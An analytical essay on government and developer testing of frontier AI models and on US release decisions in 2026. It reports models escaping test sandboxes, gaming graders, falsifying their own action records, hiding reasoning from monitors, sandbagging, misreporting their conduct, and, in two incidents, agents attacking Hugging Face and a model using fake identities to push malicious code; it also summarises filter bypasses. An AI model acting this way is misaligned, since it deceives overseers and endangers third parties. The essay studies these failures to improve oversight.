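In biology, people at least agree that making a dangerous virus would be a catastrophe, and they can test models on the steps. For loss of control, researchers haven't agreed on a task that a model would have to complete before it became dangerous. A model might copy itself to another company's computers, sabotage research on its successor, or do something nobody has thought of.

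Developers therefore test behavior that might be a warning sign. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. In most of them, the model could complete its task only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often Anthropic's models used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

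| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The comparison with earlier models is encouraging, although Mythos 5.2 also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested. But nobody knows how to convert a score of 3.1% into a probability of catastrophe. A model that scores zero could still do serious harm unrelated to sandboxes, and one that scores 20% might only be taking shortcuts to finish its work.

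Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight main claims. One is that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", which roughly means that the company has considered the important ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Tests can't establish this, because the company designs them around the dangers it has already thought of. Anthropic also says its argument could fail if, for example, models are better at acting covertly than it believes, or their abilities change suddenly as they grow larger.

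### The safety case

Anthropic's chain of claims resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the aerospace, nuclear and car industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists inability, control and alignment as the three usual grounds for an AI safety case, citing 2024 work by Clymer, Balesni and others.

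| Ground | Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause serious harm | Capability tests | Better elicitation, new tools or further training |
| Control | The model could cause serious harm, but safeguards prevent it | Safeguard tests and security checks | A way around the filters, or stolen weights |
| Alignment | The model could cause serious harm, but it is trustworthy and won't | Propensity tests and study of its internal workings | Different behavior outside the tests |

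An inability argument is the simplest kind, but its claim has to be broad. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the developer claims that its system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". To make a control argument, the developer would also have to show that nobody will unlock the system's dangerous abilities or steal its weights.

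Writing the argument out makes it easier for others to find gaps that a simple pass or fail would hide. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* describes a check on an example case for a company called RobotCorp. Part of the case relied on the claim that a model couldn't cause harm by scheming, or secretly working against its developer, unless it was stealthy and understood its own situation. The reviewers noticed the case hadn't shown that every dangerous path required both abilities. Other parts of the case filled this gap by addressing each path separately and adding controls.

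### When a developer can no longer claim inability

The inability argument becomes harder to make as models improve. Anthropic's biology assessments in 2025 and 2026 show this happening gradually. The Western Journal quotes the company as saying its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

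In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for helping to make new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of the threshold.

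In November, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work on difficult problems with Mythos 5.2. In one of the two scenarios, which involved viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These figures are opinions, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no model.

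Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below the threshold for new weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what result would have put the model above that threshold. If nobody decides this in advance, the accepted level of danger can gradually rise with each release.

A developer that can't claim inability has to rely on control or alignment. Control needs filters that almost never fail, so testers again have to prove that a rate is very low. It is little use for downloadable models, because users can remove the filters. Alignment is even harder to show, and METR gave it little weight in its review of Anthropic's August report. For downloadable models, inability is therefore usually the only argument backed by good tests.

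### Using tests as an alarm

Defenders of testing can accept nearly all of this. A smoke alarm is worth having even though it can't prove that a house will never burn down. Government tests could likewise trigger precautions and show which models need the most attention and how quickly the danger is growing, without proving that any model is safe.

Test results have already led developers to take precautions. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training make biological weapons. The Hindustan Times article says that results like those on the virology test influenced such decisions. The laboratory trial later suggested that the virology scores had overstated how much help novices would get. But the companies were right not to wait for the trial, because good filters take months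 to build.

Comparisons between models are also more robust than the scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* describes a study that tried 33 scaffolds with more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made the exact scores hard to predict, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. A government that didn't trust the exact scores could still use such a ranking to choose which models to put through expensive laboratory trials.

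A test used as an alarm needs a threshold. The METR article gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change how people see the risk. A trial with as many participants as the 2025 one would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20%. Officials could decide beforehand what a developer must do after such a result, and treat a smaller or unclear difference as a reason for another trial.

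The article proposes running such trials about twice a year and using faster benchmarks for models released in between. It notes that this works only if developers can still strengthen a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. For a downloadable model, the laboratory trial would have to come before the developer publishes the weights.

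## Can a model under test distort the result?

Testers who prompt a model badly will underestimate what it can do. The model's own behavior during a test can also distort the result, in either direction:

- It can cheat, which means getting a high score without doing the task the tester had in mind. A model that is supposed to break into a server might find the answer on a website instead.
- It can recognise a test and behave better than it would with a customer.
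- It can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that knows how to grow a virus might give wrong answers to questions about it.

| Behavior | Effect on a capability test | Effect on a safeguard or propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Model looks more capable than it is | Model looks safer, if it satisfies the scorer without behaving well |
| Recognising a test and behaving better | Little, if the model still makes a full effort | Model looks safer than it is |
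| Deliberately underperforming | Model looks less capable than it is | Safeguards can look better, because a successful attack gets a useless answer |

Cheating on a capability test is probably the least dangerous of these errors for release decisions, since it makes officials too careful, while most of the others make a dangerous model look safe. But testers can't correct for cheating by counting every such run as a failure, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. The corrected score would then be too low.

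### CAISI's search through its own tests

CAISI reviewed the records of its past tests to see how often models had cheated. Hamin and Edelman reported the results in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* in December 2025. They divide cheating into two categories. In *solution contamination*, the model gets information that gives away the answer. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the scoring software without doing the task as intended. CAISI's *Background* explains that the study did not try to judge whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

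| Benchmark | Task | How models cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in real software | Looked up the later, corrected code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix old bugs in real software | Switched off checks in the code, or wrote code that suited only the test | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Attack a server through a specified flaw | Crashed the server in some other way | 4.8% |

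These figures are lower bounds, because the search could have missed some cases. They also average over several models, and all the grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which gamed the grader on 5 of 498 tasks, or 1%.

Cheating on even a small share of tasks matters when honest successes are rare. If a model could solve 10% of CVE-Bench honestly and passed another 4.8% by cheating, it would score 14.8%, almost one and a half times what it should.

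Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and every guess was wrong.

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to review them, a method it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three models read each transcript, along with a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of what did and didn't count, and the intended solution. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

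CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that other testers review their transcripts too, share them where they can, close loopholes, and state and enforce clear rules. It also recommends that benchmark designers specify which tools a model may use. CAISI learned only by reading transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without.

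CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet use in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved sites. Such limits can be too strict. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up any further information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. A model tested under that rule could look weaker than it would be if an attacker used it without the rule.

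### Every model UK AISI checked tried to cheat

Newer models cheat as well. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model UK AISI had checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the test software for the answer. UK AISI reads the transcripts behind its published results, and to its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat.

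More capable models did not cheat more often, so UK AISI thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. An earlier study by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers, which CAISI cites, found that more capable models generally cheated more. The results may differ because the earlier study used impossible versions of benchmarks, on which models could score only by cheating.

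UK AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. A tester therefore can't rely on a model's account of how it got its score.

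### When a model recognises the test

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra as reporting more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. UK AISI has seen similar signs in other companies' models. The Chinese-language article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in nearly every run of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering the possibility gives the model a chance to act differently, even if it doesn't believe it is being evaluated.

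The effect on a propensity test could be large. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs, testers will measure a rate of

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

If it suspects a test in only 10% of real uses, customers will see a rate of

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%, almost five times as high.

This makes improved test results hard to interpret. Mythos 5.2 went outside its test sandbox far less often than Mythos 5, but its output also expressed more suspicion that it was in a test. Either better training or better test recognition could have caused the drop. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the better behavior of newer models in another set of tests.

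Testers check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes the test, but that reasoning is becoming less useful as evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than UK AISI expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving things out of it when told to. In simulations where testers told models to get past a monitor that saw only their actions, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior requires long reasoning or is hard to hide.

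### When a model holds back

Deliberate underperformance is harder to study, because a model that hides an ability gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks it.

Refusals can distort a test result, but they are easy to detect. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from hacking tests of nine models and found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. Its low score on those tasks gave no information about its ability. The testers could see this because the model kept apologizing and declining. If a model seemed to try hard and made a subtle mistake near the end, the transcript would show no such sign.

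Researchers train models to underperform to see whether testers can undo it. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of papers from December 2025, describes one such study. Neither training the models not to refuse nor training them on other tasks where they weren't holding back recovered their full performance. According to the review, a model that learned to underperform by itself might be harder to detect than these artificial ones, or easier if it wrote out its strategy.

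So a government can't yet assume that a model with a low score on a dangerous task lacks the ability, even if the score stays low after further training. The study shows that models can be made to hide an ability, but it is much weaker evidence that frontier models do so on government tests.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published METR's account of the incident in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

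OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days trying to make a cheat look like an honest solution, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

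The attack grew out of this effort. About 700 agents joined it, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. They already had the answers, so they would have gained little by stealing them. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to beat.

The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained some false output. The investigators saw only small, obvious attempts, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

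OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the three investigators spent only six days on its premises. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they couldn't query the internal model responsible for most of the activity.

### Attacks on real people during a UK AISI test

Later that month, something similar happened at UK AISI, a government institute. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, a model acted against real people or organizations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

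In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented it.

UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve without going outside the exercise. The instructions also didn't forbid deceiving people. But Mythos 5 misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task, so the mistakes in the instructions are only part of the explanation.

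The institute found out on July 28, three days after the behavior began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It stopped the tests within an hour. It had not set up live monitoring of the runs. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praises UK AISI's openness but asks why it ran the test without tighter controls four days after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The criticism seems fair, because UK AISI's own July study of cheating described a model that had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems.

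Mythos 5 was unusually prone to this behavior. When Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for UK AISI whether the model attacked people because it thought they were part of the simulation. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express reports in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that clear evidence that a target was real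 did not reduce the rate of attacks.

Recognizing a test can make a model behave worse as well as better. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sensible because, after release, the model could mistake a real situation for a simulation and harm real people.

### What the incidents mean for government testing

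A government that tests models for dangerous abilities takes on some of the risk it is trying to measure. It asks a powerful model to attack something, often with the safeguards off, and a mistake can put people at risk who never agreed to take part. Such mistakes are common. In the four earlier break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had left the connection open by mistake.

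In its October follow-up, UK AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Open internet access is no longer standard in UK AISI's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). CAISI had announced tighter limits more than seven months before the incident, mainly to stop models from looking up answers. If UK AISI had applied the same limits to this exercise, the limits might have protected the public as well as the accuracy of the score.

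Government testers also need people and tools to watch tests as they run. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned after the incident that detection after the fact would not be enough. Investigating afterwards is also expensive: METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days, which OpenAI provided free. Paying for that much computing would take 4% of CAISI's annual appropriation.

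UK AISI published its report about a week after discovering the problem. CAISI has mostly stopped publishing since June 2026, so the public might never hear of a similar incident there. The American state laws require developers, but not government testers, to report serious incidents. A regime that makes government tests routine would need to extend that requirement to the testers.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

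Transcript review is the best-developed defense against cheating. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint guide by CAISI, UK AISI and other testers to building and checking AI tools for this review. But the method depends on a complete and truthful record. The Hugging Face agents falsified small parts of theirs, and Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one because it didn't cover all the relevant transcripts. Review also takes time, which a tester with four days before a release may not have. It does little against deliberate underperformance, because the transcript of a convincing deliberate failure looks like the transcript of any other failure.

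Hidden variants of a test can expose some of what transcripts miss. Testers can score a model's program with extra checks that the model never sees, so that code written only to pass the visible checks fails. They can also include a few impossible tasks, where any pass means that the model cheated or the scorer is faulty. But in both of the summer's incidents, tasks that were or seemed impossible helped lead models towards attacking real systems, so testers should use impossible tasks only in a sealed environment. And if the model recognises every variant as a test, comparing its results won't show how it behaves outside tests.

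More realistic tasks are harder for a model to recognize as tests. American regulators made emissions tests more realistic after Volkswagen cheated on them, but doing the same safely for AI is harder. A hacking test on the real internet can hurt people, while an imitation internet may contain details that reveal it is fake.

Testers could instead analyse only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested. If it showed suspicion in 95% of 1,000 runs, they would have 50 left. Even if the model did not misbehave in any of the 50, its true rate of misbehavior could still be about 6%. It might also have suspected a test in some of those runs without writing it down.

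Monitoring a model after release could show whether it behaves as well for customers as it did for testers, because in real use there may be no test for it to recognise. But monitoring finds problems only once people are exposed to them, and it can't reveal an ability that nobody has yet drawn out. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. The developer also holds most of the records, so officials could compare the model's behaviour before and after release only if the developer shared them.

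## What happens when a test finds something dangerous?

Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results. In the United States, the developer has usually decided how to respond to a dangerous result. But in June 2026, the federal government delayed new models from two companies within a two-week period, without a published rule for either decision.

### How often companies respond in public

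In a study that Harvard's Belfer Center published on November 18, 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count the responses to dangerous test results. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and listed 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as bad results for an identifiable model or developer that could be a real hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that they had set beforehand.

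For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and link it explicitly to the finding.

Suppose UK AISI reports a trick that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. The study counts a response if the company blocks the trick and credits UK AISI's report, but not if the company blocks it the same afternoon and publishes nothing, or announces "improved safeguards" without mentioning UK AISI.

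The 86% therefore measures how often outsiders can't see a response, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have left 43% of the significant findings unaddressed. Some silence is reasonable, because describing a fix can reveal the trick. But a regulator reading the public record can't tell whether a company that stayed silent fixed the problem.

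Governments rarely acted on the findings either. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in industries such as food, drugs and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the fix.

### Findings that led to a fix

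Some government findings have led to quick fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over a session and impersonate the user on websites they were logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

That same month, Anthropic reported that government testers had got around its filters by encoding harmful exchanges so the filters didn't recognize them. It said it had redesigned its safeguards against that whole type of attack.

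Both were flaws in the protections, and the companies could fix them without losing sales. A capability test may instead show that the model itself is dangerous. The company then has to limit who can use the model or delay its launch. That costs far more, so the company has less reason to act unless someone forces it to.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Its third section gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a procedure for powerful new models:

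- The agencies develop a classified benchmark of how good a model is at hacking.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence agency, decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
- A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

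Under the order's wording, the 30 days run up to the release to the first outside partners. News reports often describe them as running up to the public launch, which could come weeks later.

All of this is voluntary. Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the order gives nobody the FDA's power to refuse approval.

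The government also settled for less time than it first wanted. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14. CBS News reports that Trump called off the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want to slow innovation.

The order's biggest gap is that it prescribes no response to a bad result. A model that scores above the threshold qualifies for review, but the developer may release it whatever the reviewers find. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the procedure wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST's director, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

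In practice, a developer might find it hard to refuse. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that taking part in the framework could be close to compulsory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

### The ban on exporting Mythos and Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different, compulsory power to stop two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on June 9. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

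On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone that day.

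The trigger seems to have been a finding by researchers at another company, Amazon, who got around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials.

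Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this was a narrow bypass and did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

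The Amazon report may not have been the only reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this concern with it.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, an export regulation, lets the Commerce Department require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

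Both are a poor fit. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the software stays where it is. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

An export control also targets the wrong people if the worry is misuse, because it restricts foreigners but not American criminals. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality.

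Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including former AI czar David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier and to have had little influence on the decision. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

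Lutnick eased the ban on June 26 by letting a list of trusted organizations use Mythos, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on July 1. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

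By then Anthropic had changed Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter, built in close cooperation with the government, that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the earlier safeguards did. This is the sort of response the Belfer researchers looked for, since Anthropic disclosed the finding, the fix and the fix's drawback. But Amazon made the finding, and the government put pressure on Anthropic.

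Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, CAISI's results don't explain why the government had to force the model off the market. American officials, UK AISI and others had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before its release, and the government had allowed the launch.

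### The delay of GPT-5.6

Before the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first request of this kind before a release.

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a limited preview. No law required this, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight, so it may not have felt free to refuse.

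OpenAI's own tests hadn't shown a need for a delay on this scale. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but couldn't turn them into a complete attack unaided, which put it below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because such thresholds can't capture every way of using a model. It also objected to making government control of access the norm, arguing that this keeps the best tools from the people who defend networks.

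The Trump administration reportedly wanted time for American intelligence agencies to find threats before criminals and foreign governments could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It approved customers case by case, and its criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

Accounts conflict on how the delay ended. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI ran more tests. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied any approval, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official pointed to the June order's clause against licensing and said the decision was entirely the company's. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet'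 after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned the public launch for Thursday, July 9.

| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | License requirement, three days after release | Request for a limited launch, before release |
| Legal basis | Export control law, used in a new way | None |
| Who acted | Commerce Secretary, amid a dispute among presidential advisers | National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office |
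| CAISI's part | Apparently tested the model before the ban; later tested old and new safeguards | Reportedly ran extra tests before the public launch |
| Length | June 12 to 30; some access to Mythos from June 26 | June 26 to July 9 |
| How it ended | New filter and promises to the government | Public launch, after an approval that the White House denies giving |

CAISI's tests may have mattered more for GPT-5.6, if they really came just before the approval, but Transformer describes the center's role in both episodes as peripheral. Neither government action followed a published test result that another developer could compare with its own.

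### A review under unpublished rules

The framework that the June order called for might have made the next case more predictable. The White House said on August 3 that the framework was final and planned to meet with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework isn't classified, unlike its benchmarks and thresholds, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

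The framework was still unpublished on September 10, and the White House doesn't appear to have released it since. Nobody has to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place. OpenAI is the only developer that has clearly said it used the process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the review "productive". Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, but it did so before the framework was finished.

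Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the draft framework. A large company that has read the draft can plan its release dates around the review, while a start-up may not learn that its model is covered until officials call. Groups from the left and right have jointly asked the White House to publish the framework.

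### A rule fixed in advance or a decision each time

With a fixed rule, a developer knows before testing what each result will lead to. For example, if a model takes over a certain test network in more than half of its attempts, the rule might restrict the model to vetted users until its safeguards have survived two weeks of attack.

If that network had been UK AISI's Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra always solved and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, GPT-5.6 would have launched on time and GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to wait. Instead, the government delayed GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November without any publicly known hold. Officials may have had good reasons, since companies had had five more months to prepare by then and the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has its safeguards on. But the government hasn't explained the difference, so the next developer can't learn from it.

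A rule also gives outsiders a chance to object before it applies to anyone. Hoefer contrasts this with separate decisions that each set a precedent and eventually work together like a rule nobody debated. Anthropic opposed the June ban but wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

Deciding case by case has advantages when the danger is new. Writing a regulation with public comment can take a year or more, but in 2026 several major models came out within months of each other, and tests went out of date almost as fast. Officials deciding case by case can also use intelligence they can't publish. If a foreign group really had gained access to Mythos, that would have been a reason to act quickly, whatever the model had scored on a benchmark.

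Security also justifies keeping part of a rule secret. A developer that knew the test questions or the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. This argument applies to the benchmark and its threshold, but it is much weaker for the rest of the procedure, such as who decides, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal. The White House could publish those parts without revealing any test questions.

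Discretion makes favoritism easier. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving officials a say in early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, which quotes him, notes that the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and that Anthropic was suing over it.

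Anthropic then received a legal order with penalties, while OpenAI received a request. One innocent explanation is that Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not. Two cases are too few to show bias, but nobody can rule it out because the government gave no detailed reasons for the ban.

Discretion can also help or hurt customers. A bank on the approved list could use GPT-5.6 to find security flaws in its systems about two weeks before an unlisted rival could. Altman supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

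A fixed rule could also favor some companies, especially if they helped write it. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

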